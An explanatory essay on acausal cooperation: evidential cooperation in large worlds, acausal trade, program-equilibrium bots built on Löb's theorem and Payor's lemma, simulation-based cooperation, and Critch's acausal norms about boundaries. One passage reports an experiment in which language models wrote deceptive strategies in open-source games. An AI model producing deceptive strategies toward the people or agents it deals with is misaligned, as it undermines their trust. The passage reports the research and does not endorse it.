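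If we switch, every correlated forest-lover switches too, and each one that does so costs us 10 forests. Every correlated music-lover also switches, which gains us 25 forests each. With *f* forest-lovers, including us, and *m* music-lovers, switching pays when

25 × *m* > 10 × *f*

or in other words when there are more than 40 per cent as many music-lovers as forest-lovers. The music-lovers can do the same calculation from their side, and they gain only when *f* is more than 40 per cent of *m*.

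| Forest-lovers | Music-lovers | Change in forests | Change in concerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | −250 | +2,200 |
| 100 | 100 | +1,500 | +1,500 |
| 100 | 300 | +6,500 | −500 |

With 300 music-lovers, we would gain a great deal, but they would lose. They would have no reason to switch, so we could not treat our own switching as evidence that they will. But if each of the 300 switches only a third of its resources, both sides gain 1,500, as they do when the groups are equal.

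The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that our switching makes every other civilisation only one percentage point more likely to switch. If there were just one music-lover, we would be giving up 10 forests for an expected 0.25. With *N* others of each kind, we expect to lose 10 + 0.1*N* forests and gain 0.25*N*, so switching is worthwhile once *N* reaches 67. When *N* is very large, the 10 forests we give up ourselves hardly matter. The exact strength of our influence also hardly matters, because halving it halves both the gains and the remaining losses. But its relative strength still matters. If the groups are equal in size, our influence over music-lovers must be more than 40 per cent as strong as our influence over other forest-lovers.

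Oesterheld allows that the decisions of 99.99 per cent of agents may be unrelated to ours, perhaps because those agents have never heard of the argument. If that leaves a billion agents whose decisions are related to ours, and our cooperating raises the probability that each of them cooperates by 1 percentage point, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

This may look like Pascal's wager again, with a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous prize. Oesterheld answers by imagining a box of a million balls, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of being blue. The box almost certainly contains many blue balls, just as a small effect on each of a billion separate decisions almost certainly produces many cooperators. That is a good answer if the 1 per cent applies to each agent separately. But it might instead mean a 1 per cent chance that our choice is linked to everyone's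 and a 99 per cent chance that it is linked to nobody's. Cooperating would then be a long shot with a huge prize, and people who distrust such bets would have their usual reasons to distrust this one.

### Not tit for tat

Distant agents can't play tit for tat, the strategy of helping only those who have helped you. Oesterheld argues that they shouldn't imitate it by helping only those who could repay them.

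Suppose that we value forests and can easily make music, that a second civilisation loves music and can easily make sculpture, and that a third loves sculpture and can easily protect forests. We can't do anything for the sculpture-lovers, and the music-lovers can't do anything for us. If we only help civilisations that could help us in return, that is evidence that the sculpture-lovers have the same policy and won't protect forests. If we help whoever we can easily help, that is evidence that the sculpture-lovers will do the same and protect forests. All three civilisations gain from the second policy, although no two of them could have traded with each other.

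A calculation of Oesterheld's shows how impartial this policy is. Suppose that *n* agents, all with different goals, will certainly make the same choice. Each can produce an amount *u* of what it values itself, or produce an amount *v* for each of *k* agents picked at random from the *n*. If they all serve themselves, each gets *u*. If they all help others, each of the *n* agents has a *k*/*n* chance of picking you, so you can expect

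*n* × (*k*/*n*) × *v* = *k* × *v*

Helping is therefore better whenever *kv* is greater than *u*. If you can help only one other agent, helping is better whenever you can serve its goals even slightly more efficiently than your own. Your own values get no special weight, even though nobody in the example is an altruist.

Real cases would be less symmetrical, and Oesterheld proposes that all the participants pursue one compromise utility function, a weighted sum of everyone's values. The compromise covers every agent whose decision is correlated with ours, including those who could never benefit us directly. It gives us no reason to serve values that no correlated agent holds. Agents who share the music-lovers' tastes but would do nothing for anyone else will also enjoy our concerts, but this requires nothing extra from us, since the same concerts serve them all.

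### How much influence we can use

Your decisions may be evidence about far more agents than you can cooperate with. Suppose kind people everywhere have similar temperaments, so that when you give to charity out of kindness, you have evidence that millions of others do too. You can use that correlation only by thinking about it, and once you give *because* of what your giving indicates about others, you are acting on a reason that most of them don't have. Oesterheld makes the general point that doing something only for a certain reason gives you no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason. If you play the letter game with nineteen people who make fun of superrationality, cooperating on superrational grounds is no evidence that they will cooperate.

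So your usable influence is mostly over agents who take this kind of reasoning seriously. A large enough universe would still contain a great many of them, and the decision still depends on how your influence divides between those who share your values and those who don't. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden guesses that a person's actions are at least 10 per cent as much evidence about people with different values as about people with the same values. At 10 per cent, exchanging 10 forests for 25 concerts would not be worthwhile for groups of equal size, because the other side would have to gain more than ten times what your side gave up. The choice between 1 unit and 100 in Oesterheld's example would easily meet that condition.

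Greater cooperation could also help agents whose goals are the opposite of ours, such as a civilisation that wants fewer forests when we want more. If we stayed out to avoid encouraging cooperation in general, we would lose the help of other cooperators without stopping these agents from getting theirs. Agents similar to us would presumably also consider whether the spread of cooperation serves their own values. If it is bad for forest-lovers because it helps forest-haters, the forest-haters will find that it is good for them and carry on cooperating.

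### Unequal partners

Agents with different resources and knowledge would rarely face symmetric choices, and it may be unclear what would count as another civilisation doing the same as us. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden suggests considering the more abstract choice of whether to follow a certain procedure. An agent following it looks for a joint plan that every participant expects to be better than pursuing its own values alone, and that is fair and natural enough for the others to find. It then does its part in that plan. The argument for following this procedure doesn't depend on an agent's particular circumstances, so a rich civilisation and a poor one could both find it convincing.

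In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can give Alice any sum he likes. They choose without seeing each other's move. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If the procedure sets Bob's payment at $2.33, Alice expects to gain half of that, less the $1 she pays, or about 17 cents. Bob expects to gain half of $5, less the $2.33 he pays, which is also about 17 cents. Both would expect to gain from any payment between $2 and $2.50.

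To generalise this, let *c*₁ be the amount by which Alice thinks her following the plan raises the probability that Bob does, and *c*₂ the amount by which Bob thinks his choice raises the probability that Alice does. Alice gives up *l*₁ and receives *g*₁ if Bob does his part, while Bob gives up *l*₂ and receives *g*₂ if Alice does hers. Alice expects to gain if *c*₁*g*₁ is greater than *l*₁, and Bob expects to gain if *c*₂*g*₂ is greater than *l*₂. If either of them can scale their contribution up or down, some plan suits both exactly when

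(*c*₁ × *c*₂ × *g*₁ × *g*₂) / (*l*₁ × *l*₂) > 1

In the example, the left side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5, or 1.25. The parties don't need to be equally powerful, since one party's ability to do a lot of good cheaply can make up for the other's inability to do so. Differences in their beliefs can be more damaging. If Alice estimates her influence at 80 percentage points and Bob estimates his at 20, the average is still 50, but the left side falls to 0.8 and no payment suits them both.

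A deal that would fail between two agents can work between two large populations. Suppose that Alice wants only paperclips, which cost her $6 each to make, but she could make staples for $1. Bob wants only staples, and either item costs him $6 to make. If each has 10 percentage points of influence over whether the other cooperates, the product of their influence and the gains from trade is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6, or 0.06. A deal requires more than 1. Now suppose that there are vast numbers of agents like Alice and like Bob, and that each has only 20 points of influence over others with the same goal. Almost all of the loss from cooperating comes from like-minded agents who also cooperate, so the loss shrinks along with this influence. Dividing 0.06 by 0.2 × 0.2 gives 1.5, and a deal is possible. With equal numbers on each side, every Alice could give up one paperclip to make six staples if every Bob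 made between two and three paperclips, giving up one staple for each. If one side were more numerous, each of its members could do proportionately less.

Finnveden assumes here that everyone knows these numbers and knows that the others know them, which is unlikely among distant civilisations. He also describes a game in which the procedure fails. X and Y can each press a button that takes $1 from themselves and $1 from Z and gives the other $3. Z can press a button that costs Z $1 and gives X and Y $1 each. Anyone can transfer money to anyone else. If only X and Y press, they gain $2 each and Z loses $2. If all three press, X and Y gain $3 each and Z loses $3, so the group gains $3. That is too little to give X and Y the $2 each they could get without Z and also leave Z no worse off. X and Y would rather cooperate without Z, while Z would rather nobody cooperated. The procedure fails because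 it compares the joint plan only with no cooperation, not with what smaller groups could do.

### Putting a number on it

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden estimates how much difference all this makes to someone who already cares a little about distant strangers' goals. Suppose that you can give 1 unit of benefit to a random distant civilisation's values or *x* units to your own. If a fraction *f* of a benefit to their values also counts as a benefit by yours, on average, you should help them when *x* is less than *f*. Once you include the evidence that your choice gives about others, you should help them whenever *x* is less than

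*f* + *r* × (1 − *f*)

where *r* compares your average influence over civilisations with different values to your average influence over those with similar ones. Finnveden guesses that *f* is about 18 per cent and *r* about a third. The break-even point then rises from 0.18 to about 0.45, making help for distant civilisations roughly two and a half times as valuable as before. Finnveden calls these inputs terrible, and thinks that more careful ones would give a factor between 1.5 and 10. The factor depends heavily on where you start. With the same *r*, someone who valued strangers' goals at only 2 per cent of their own would end up caring about them 17 times as much, though still less than the person who started at 18 per cent.

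Finnveden's practical interest was in how AI systems built on Earth might one day treat distant civilisations. This raised the question of whether the compromise should also cover distant "misaligned" AIs, whose values differ greatly from what their makers intended. Finnveden doubts that such AIs control many more civilisations than evolved species do, and thinks that our decisions are weaker evidence about the AIs' decisions than about those of evolved species. Including the AIs would therefore at most double the value of helping distant civilisations in general. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden does not think that caring about these AIs' values significantly weakens the case for working on AI alignment.

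Oesterheld discussed the idea again in August 2025 on the podcast The Filan Cabinet, whose host introduced it as "a relatively simple application of weird decision theory". The host said that even a small probability of a very large multiverse is enough reason to pursue something closer to an average of agents' aims than to your own. The Center on Long-Term Risk writes in its *Overview* of the subject that some of the research took place there and at its predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute, but that ECL is no longer one of its priorities.

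## The view that agents can trade by predicting one another

In acausal trade, each side only has to predict the other well enough to make its own help conditional on the other's. The two sides don't have to decide alike, as they do in cooperation through correlation.

Since each side acts on a prediction, the value of the deal depends on how good the predictions are. Suppose that the music-lovers exist with probability *e*. If they exist, they predict our choice correctly with probability *p*, and they protect forests only when they predict that we will make music. The chance of their protecting forests is then *ep* if we make music and *e*(1 − *p*) if we don't. For an EDT agent, making music raises that chance by

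*e* × (2*p* − 1)

If *e* is 10 per cent and *p* is 90 per cent, this comes to 8 percentage points, so the deal is worthwhile only if the forests are worth more than 12.5 times what we give up for the music. If the music-lovers' predictions are no better than chance, no deal is worthwhile.

An agent can't cheat a good predictor by backing out at the last moment, because the predictor would have foreseen this and never done its part, according to the article on acausal trade at LessWrong, an online forum where people developed much of this theory. Causal decision theorists reject this argument for the same reason that they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

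The same article gives an example in which the agents are simply algorithms. Algorithm T pursues a goal for which time is the most useful resource, and algorithm S pursues one for which space is. Neither knows whether it will run somewhere with plenty of time or somewhere with plenty of space. Suppose, for illustration, that the two are equally likely, and that a place is worth 10 to the algorithm it suits and 1 to the other. If both algorithms always serve themselves, T can expect 5.5. If each serves the other's goal whenever it lands in a place that suits the other, T can expect 10, with 5 from the chance that it lands somewhere with plenty of time and 5 from the chance that S does. So a programmer who cared only about T's goal would want T to make this exchange, provided that S does so only if it predicts that T will.

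The idea grew out of Hofstadter's superrationality. In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher argued that you can infer from your own choice what similar agents will do, and based a theory of morality on this. Drescher's agents still had to resemble one another. In 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong. An updateless agent considers how others will predict it when it chooses its policy, even if they are quite unlike it, so it was natural to ask whether such agents could trade.

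Each side's prediction depends on the other's, so the reasoning could go on forever, but research on computer programs that read each other's code shows that it can end.

### Programs that recognise their copies

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. Each program reads the other's source code and then chooses on its player's behalf. The economist R. Preston McAfee described games like this in 1984, and several others reinvented them. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) builds on the fact that a computer can either run a program or compare its text with other texts. Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other player's program has the same text as its own, and defects otherwise.

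Suppose both players submit this program in a game with Hofstadter's payoffs. The texts match, so each player gets 3. If you submit anything else, the texts differ and the other program defects, which leaves you with at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs form a Nash equilibrium. Even a follower of CDT would be willing to submit this program, because the program you submit has a causal effect on what the other one does.

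Tennenholtz also proved that programs like this can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to keep their payoff as low as possible. Reading each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine its terms, which can be lopsided. For example, one program might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, which gives their players an average of 1.8 and 3.8. The first player accepts this because the alternative is mutual defection, which gives each player 1.

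The arrangement fails if the texts differ at all. In AXRP's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld points out that if one player types an extra space, or writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", the two programs will defect against each other. People who can talk can agree on a text beforehand, but civilisations that can't would have to write the same one by luck, character for character.

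It would be better to respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. The simplest way is to run the other program and copy its move. But if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither ever finishes.

### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) avoid the endless loop by having the programs prove things about each other. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot unless the axioms prove something false.

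Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although mutual defection also looks consistent. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which applies to systems of axioms that can express claims about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then the statement is true", it can also prove the statement itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove the quoted claim about every statement, only about those it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the claim sounds like something that any good system should accept about every statement.

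Suppose there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate. Then each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate. The proof system can carry out this argument itself, so it can prove "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates. This works even if two people write their FairBots in different programming languages, because the proofs depend on what the programs do.

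The reasoning works like a self-fulfilling prophecy, so the programmer has to choose one that leads to cooperation. Oesterheld notes on AXRP that the same logic applies to cooperation and defection. A program that defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates, will defect against a copy of itself.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could safely take advantage of them, so Barasz and colleagues prefer a variant called PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot still cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it needs an extra axiom, that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, to find the second proof.

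### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a simpler argument that also works for groups. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains it in terms of trust. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. Then □*x* → *x* means that if the group can prove that it will cooperate, it will. Critch calls a group like this trustworthy. Now suppose that every member cooperates if there is a proof that the group is trustworthy, and that this fact about the members is itself provable:

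□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*

Payor's lemma is that *x* is then provable too. The derivation uses two rules. If the system can prove a statement, it can prove that the statement is provable. And if it can prove that A implies B, it can prove that if A is provable, so is B. The system can prove each of the following lines.

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*). If everyone cooperates, the group is trustworthy. This is a truism, since if *x* is true, it is true whether or not anyone can prove it.
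2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). If there is a proof that everyone cooperates, there is a proof that the group is trustworthy. This follows from line 1 by the second rule.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. If there is a proof that the group is trustworthy, everyone cooperates. This is the assumption about the members.
4. □*x* → *x*. By line 2, a proof that everyone cooperates gives a proof of trustworthiness, and by line 3 everyone then cooperates. So the group is trustworthy.
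5. □(□*x* → *x*). The system has just proved line 4, so by the first rule it can prove that line 4 is provable.
6. *x*. Line 5 supplies what line 3 requires, so everyone cooperates.

The members don't have to reason endlessly about what the others think they think. They only have to consider what would follow from a proof that they all cooperate. A member who is bound to defect can't exploit the others. Its defection makes *x* false, but by Löb's theorem a system that could prove □*x* → *x* could also prove *x*. So if the axioms are sound, the others will find no proof of trustworthiness, and they will defect too if they cooperate only when they have one.

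Distant civilisations would have only probabilistic beliefs about each other, and Löb's theorem runs into problems when probabilities replace proofs. LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* suggests that Payor's lemma might still hold in that case, but treats this as unsettled. Critch has used the lemma to argue that distant civilisations could arrive at shared norms.

### Cooperation by simulation

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) returned to simulation and found a small change that stops the endless loop. With small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result.

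Suppose that both players submit this program, with ε set at 5 per cent. The first program will probably run the second, which will probably run the first again, and so on. But at each level the program has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating without running the other, which ends the chain. The chance that the chain continues past *n* levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. At 100 levels it is about 0.6 per cent. The average length is 1/ε, or 20 levels. When the chain ends, the program at the bottom cooperates, the one above it copies that move, and so on back to the top. Both players therefore always cooperate, however long the chain is.

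Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, with each simulation taking the place of an earlier round. A program that always defects gains little from the unconditional cooperation. With Hofstadter's payoffs, it gets 5 in 5 per cent of cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.20, compared with the 3 it could have had by cooperating. If ε is too large, though, the unconditional cooperation becomes worth exploiting. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the limit as two-thirds when a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.

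The note's main result is that the simulating program and the proof-based ones cooperate with each other. FairBot can prove that the simulating program will cooperate if FairBot does, because the simulating program either cooperates anyway or copies FairBot. By Löb's theorem, FairBot can then prove that the simulating program will cooperate, so FairBot cooperates too. PrudentBot also cooperates if its standards allow for the small chance that the simulating program cooperates with a defector. Tennenholtz's program defects against all of them. The main result is encouraging for trade between strangers, because programmers who had never met could choose quite different methods and their programs could still cooperate.

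Simulation is harder with three or more players. If each program has to simulate two others, the simulations multiply faster than random stopping ends them. When the chance of stopping, ε, is 5 per cent, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program removes numbers from the start of the list before passing it to the programs it simulates, and a program stops simulating when the first number on its list is below ε. All the branches therefore end at the same point in the list.

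Civilisations beyond each other's horizons have no shared list of random numbers. If each uses its own, each simulates a different imaginary history. One may see a third party defect and set out to punish it, while another sees everyone cooperating and does nothing. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely on simulation then cannot reach some agreements. They find that such programs can still sustain a wide range of agreements when each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each player's act, as in Treutlein's model of distant agents.

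### Trading with a simulator

Civilisations that can't submit programs to each other might still simulate each other, and this could give even a CDT agent a reason to trade. Neal makes the same argument about Newcomb's problem, for the case where you might be the predictor's simulation.

Suppose the music-lovers simulate civilisations like ours, and protect forests only if the simulated civilisation makes music. We can't tell whether we are the original civilisation or the simulation. If we are the original, we lose 10 forests by switching to music, as in the earlier example, and have no effect on the music-lovers. If we are the simulation, our music causes them to protect 25 real forests. Leaving aside any value in simulated forests, a CDT agent who cares about real ones should make music if the probability of being in the simulation is above 10/35, or about 29 per cent. At even odds, the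 expected gain is 7.5 forests. The music-lovers have a similar reason to keep their side of the bargain if, for all they know, we are simulating them.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examines how far this reasoning extends, using a Newcomb predictor who is right only 75 per cent of the time. You can think of this predictor as tossing a coin, simulating you if it lands tails and filling the box at random if it lands heads. Some philosophers would say the probability that you are the simulation is a quarter, because tails has a probability of one half and, given tails, you are equally likely to be either of the two choosers. Others would say a third, because on average one chooser in three is a simulation. Taking one box is better under CDT on either view, by about $249,000 on the first and about $333,000 on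 the second.

Their general result is that CDT can endorse the policy that looks best in advance, given suitable beliefs about who you might be, as long as the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with your policy. In some cases where a tiny change in your policy makes the other party's behaviour change abruptly, no reasonable beliefs about who you might be lead CDT to endorse that policy. It is also unclear what to believe if the other party predicts you without running a simulation. The paper suggests that you might identify with any prediction that is sure to match your choice, as if it were a copy of you. But a causal decision theorist could reply that you can't be a prediction in a notebook, because it doesn't choose anything.

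### Would a simulation of our time serve traders?

If agents trade by simulating one another, it matters whether anyone would simulate a civilisation like ours. Tom Davidson's *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* (2026) argues that traders would want to simulate our period because it comes shortly before a civilisation becomes able to commit itself permanently to deals. Davidson adds that even a simulation run for entertainment, or to study how history could have gone, would reveal who holds power after artificial general intelligence arrives, what they value, and whether they want to trade. The simulation's owners could sell this information to neighbours who do want to trade, and who would then need to run fewer simulations themselves.

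One commenter replied that nobody can be sure acausal trade happens, because every formal decision theory so far has serious flaws. Even if such trade is possible, the people simulating us might follow a decision theory that doesn't recommend it, we might have nothing they want, or the deal might take too many resources to arrange.

A defender of the argument answered that you don't need to solve ethics to know that murder is wrong. CDT seems to allow trade through simulation, and EDT and updateless decision theory both seem to favour acausal trade, so it would be enough for some powerful agents to follow any one of these theories. The commenter was not persuaded, because people are bad at working out what all the plausible theories are. For the first half-century of decision theory, nobody thought updatelessness might be worth investigating.

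The defender's answer is a good reason to think that acausal trade happens *somewhere*, if the universe is large enough. But Davidson's claim is about whoever is simulating us, and it requires interested buyers close enough to trade with them. The information also has to be worth buying. Other commenters noted that people often produce useful information without selling it. People who simulate history for entertainment might pick the most dramatic of many reruns, which would be a poor guide to what usually happens. A civilisation might also run its simulations after settling all its deals, or when it had too few resources left to trade. There are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so traders would have to rely on samples, which would invite free riding. It seems safer to conclude only that a simulation of our period *could* be useful to acausal traders, if its owners knew of any.

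### From programs to civilisations

In a program game, each program receives the other's code, which is already a kind of contact. Civilisations beyond each other's horizons would have to work out each other's code from what they know about physics, evolution and how societies develop. Oesterheld expects that even on Earth, players will not usually see each other's full code, partly because they have secrets to keep. He thinks partial information, such as a measure of how similar two programs are, may sometimes be enough. Countries have similar information about one another, since they can read each other's laws and constitutions.

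Some experiments use players more complicated than FairBot. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs that could read one another. The models produced both cooperative and deceptive strategies, but they could still see the other player's code.

The need for proofs is another obstacle. It is easy to prove that a ten-line program will cooperate, but it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do. Critch has shown that FairBots can still cooperate when they search only for proofs up to a certain length, even if their limits differ, as long as both limits are high enough. But a civilisation could use this result only if it made its decisions by a rule as clear as FairBot's. On AXRP, Oesterheld and the host treat the proofs as a metaphor for agents who have good beliefs about each other,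 and the host adds that something like Löb's theorem may or may not hold for such agents.

The range of possible partners is also immense, so *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* proposes that we predict clusters of civilisations instead of individual ones. After colonising many galaxies, we might learn enough about how civilisations develop to see that their values nearly always fall into one of a few clusters. As a toy example, suppose that some civilisations care only about happiness and keep their people in pleasant illusions, while the rest care only about truth and live joyless lives of study. Each kind could serve the other's values a good deal while giving up little of its own. Civilisations very similar to us would already be doing most of what we want, and very different ones might be too hard to trade with, so the best partners would be somewhere in between. Civilisations that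 wanted to trade would also try to be easy to predict. All this requires different civilisations to identify roughly the same clusters, even though each starts with only its own history as data.

A commenter on the proposal doubted that real agents could be linked in this way, because none can carry out functional decision theory exactly and different agents will use different approximations. You can therefore safely count on only your exact copies to choose as you do, and they share your values, so you have nothing to trade with them. Another commenter replied that people predict each other with rough rules of thumb in ordinary trade, and that this works well enough. But distant civilisations would never find out when their rules of thumb were wrong, as people in ordinary trade do.

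Predicting clusters also changes the bargain. Suppose that the music-lovers protect forests if they predict that most forest-loving civilisations make music. If we are a forest-loving civilisation, our choice is then evidence about what the others do, and so about what the music-lovers have predicted, as in Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem. An EDT agent could make music for that reason. It would need to be correlated only with other forest-lovers, who are more likely than the music-lovers to think as it does. A CDT agent would still make no music, just as it would take both boxes in Neal's problem.

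## The view that general norms matter more than particular trades

A trade with a predicted cluster of civilisations still has a particular partner and particular terms. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch argues that we should focus on working out which general rules most civilisations would accept, rather than on deals like this.

Critch accepts that civilisations with no contact could have something to offer each other. Simulating each other to reach a bargain takes a lot of computation, though, and a written argument about the other side can reach the same conclusion with much less. Such an argument need not go on forever, since the proof of Payor's lemma is only six lines long.

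Dealing with one partner at a time is also wasteful. Making paperclips, for example, pleases only those who like paperclips. If we could work out what civilisations in general value and produce that, many of them at once would have a reason to reward us.

Critch adds that civilisations can do more than exchange goods. Each has some say in what they collectively value or tolerate. They could agree on rules against harming third parties, which are no harder to write down than trades, and they could refuse certain kinds of trade, as countries do when they impose an embargo. They could not count votes or check whether others complied. Our say would presumably come from others having to include civilisations like ours when they work out what civilisations tend to conclude.

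### How a norm can support itself

Each civilisation's reason for backing a norm is partly that the others back it, which looks circular. Critch's solution is for each to reflect on the *procedure* of reflecting. For example, I consider people who think over the norm of not entering someone's home without permission, and who support it if it passes. If I find that this procedure would lead them to support the norm, I support it too. Others reason in the same way about a group that includes me, so nobody has to wait for someone else to support it first. Similarly, in Payor's lemma, the members of a group all cooperate because each is ready to act on a proof that the group is trustworthy. Critch thinks the same pattern works for obeying a norm as well as for supporting it.

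According to Critch, moral philosophers, and to some extent theologians, have long done roughly this kind of reasoning about norms. Many ordinary human values are probably products of it. Some civilisations might keep a norm for its own sake and others because it is useful, and Critch doesn't try to settle which is more common.

However, the logic works for any rule. Suppose that every civilisation would paint its moons blue if it could prove that the group was trustworthy about painting moons blue. The same six lines would then prove that they all do it. Payor's lemma therefore helps explain how a norm could hold without contact, but not why civilisations would settle on one norm rather than another. To explain that, Critch relies on a feedback loop in which common behaviour becomes a focal point for parties looking for something to approve of, and their approval makes the behaviour more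 common.

### Consent and boundaries

The norms Critch most expects to find elsewhere are about respecting boundaries. For him, a boundary is anything that roughly separates the causes and effects on one side from those on the other, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side.

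Most people find the norm "find out what is in fashion each season and copy it" shallower than "get my consent before entering my home". Critch claims that this is because the consent norm concerns a boundary. Any being that maintains itself has to be separated somehow from its surroundings, so any civilisation should have the concept of a boundary. Critch added in reply to a commenter that a boundary exists whatever anyone's tastes are. When you think about a norm concerning a boundary, you can easily imagine many others thinking about the same norm.

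Critch gives other examples. If I let you influence my beliefs, you should give me true and helpful ones. One company shouldn't have free access to another's bank account. Aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and causally disconnected civilisations should get it before filling our region with copies of themselves. Since they can't send the copies, somebody here would presumably have to build them, perhaps as part of a deal. Critch also expects these norms to include patience with civilisations that are still working them out, since nobody would want rules that are impossible to discover in the time allowed.

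People know many of these norms and still treat one another badly, and Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them either. He therefore doesn't offer acausal norms as a solution to AI safety. He also thinks they give us no reason to stop trying to survive, because most species that exist want to go on existing and so would not agree to a rule against it.

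### Stealing as a test case

*Acausal normalcy* leaves out the detailed argument for boundary norms. Critch gave a fuller one for a single norm in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). There, Critch imagines asking every member of an extremely broad population of civilisations, separately, whether stealing is good or bad. Everyone knows that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. Critch calls the answer that most would give the "cosmic Schelling answer". It concerns only whether stealing counts for or against an act, other things being equal, so it allows for justified exceptions.

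Critch defines stealing broadly enough to cover aliens, as taking resources across an agent's boundary without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. Any group with plans needs some of its resources to stay where it put them, which is a simple argument for a norm against stealing. It's much harder to describe a flourishing civilisation whose norm is that stealing is *good*, because its members would waste so much effort guarding things. Even a commune needs stable expectations about who can use what. The respondents can all see that only "bad" has a simple argument behind it, and they expect one another to see this, so they converge on that answer.

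Simplicity can mislead, as Critch acknowledges. Suppose 10 per cent of the population would call something good for a simple reason, 20 per cent would call it bad for another simple reason, and 70 per cent would call it good for a reason too complicated for us to follow. We might confidently guess "bad" and be wrong.

One commenter thought the question should separate stealing from one's own group from stealing from outsiders, since a warlike civilisation might call the first bad and the second good. Critch replied that groups belong to larger systems, which can prosper through trade or perish through internal strife, so the same argument applies to groups within those systems.

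That reply works for civilisations that can affect one another. Another commenter asked about stealing from civilisations with which we have no causal connection, and suggested that successful civilisations might extend to them the norms they had learned from dealing with one another. This seems more likely if power stays widely spread than if one company takes over the world. Critch answered that the causation that matters to morality will turn out to concern computation, so causally disconnected civilisations won't be a special case. Someone then asked whether anything would select for civilisations that hold this view. This is a serious gap, because Critch's case against stealing depends on the damage theft does to systems whose parts affect one another. A civilisation that wronged another with which it had no causal connection, for example by breaking its side of an acausal deal, would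 suffer none of that damage.

Wei Dai raised a different problem, starting from the fact that people who write software with AI agents constantly shut some of them down and take back their resources. A civilisation that has conquered its planet might consist entirely of such agents, all serving one superintelligence. It might think stealing is good because asking permission wastes time, or it might never consider the question. Critch replied that if you constantly override a coding agent, it may make more sense to draw the boundary around the whole system that includes you both. He also said he had picked stealing because he was studying boundaries mathematically and wanted a word for taking things out of them, not because humans care about it. But Dai's worry remains that the norms a civilisation needs may depend on its internal organisation.

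Agents can also recognise a norm without keeping it. Critch recalls communities where everybody would have named "premarital sex is bad" as the matching answer, although most people were having premarital sex. A civilisation could likewise know the cosmic Schelling answer about stealing and steal anyway. This matters a great deal to distant agents, who gain nothing if we only know the right answer. Critch says that keeping such norms makes you a more attractive partner and saves the resources that fighting would use, but these are mainly reasons to keep them with people you might meet.

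### Goods that everyone values a little

Economics offers a separate reason to favour widely shared aims over particular trades. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant and cares about all the peasants together as much as about himself. Everyone's welfare rises with the logarithm of their income, so an extra dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble.

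A noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, but a dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does him. Giving away a dollar is therefore worth only a hundredth as much to him as keeping it, so he gives nothing. But a tax of a dollar on each of 1,000 nobles raises $1,000 for the peasants, which each noble values at ten times the dollar he pays. Nobles who refuse to give will therefore vote for the tax. They want to raise it until the peasants as a group have as much income as the nobles, which takes a tax of about 45 per cent if the nobles care nothing for one another.

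Christiano calls redistribution in this kingdom a moral public good. Like a lighthouse or an army, it benefits everyone if everyone pays, but nobody gains by paying alone. The difference is that the nobles want other people to be better off.

The research group Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, applies the idea to distant galaxies. In its example, a million people each own one galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something they all value, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values the simulations a thousand times as much as the same amount of the shared good.

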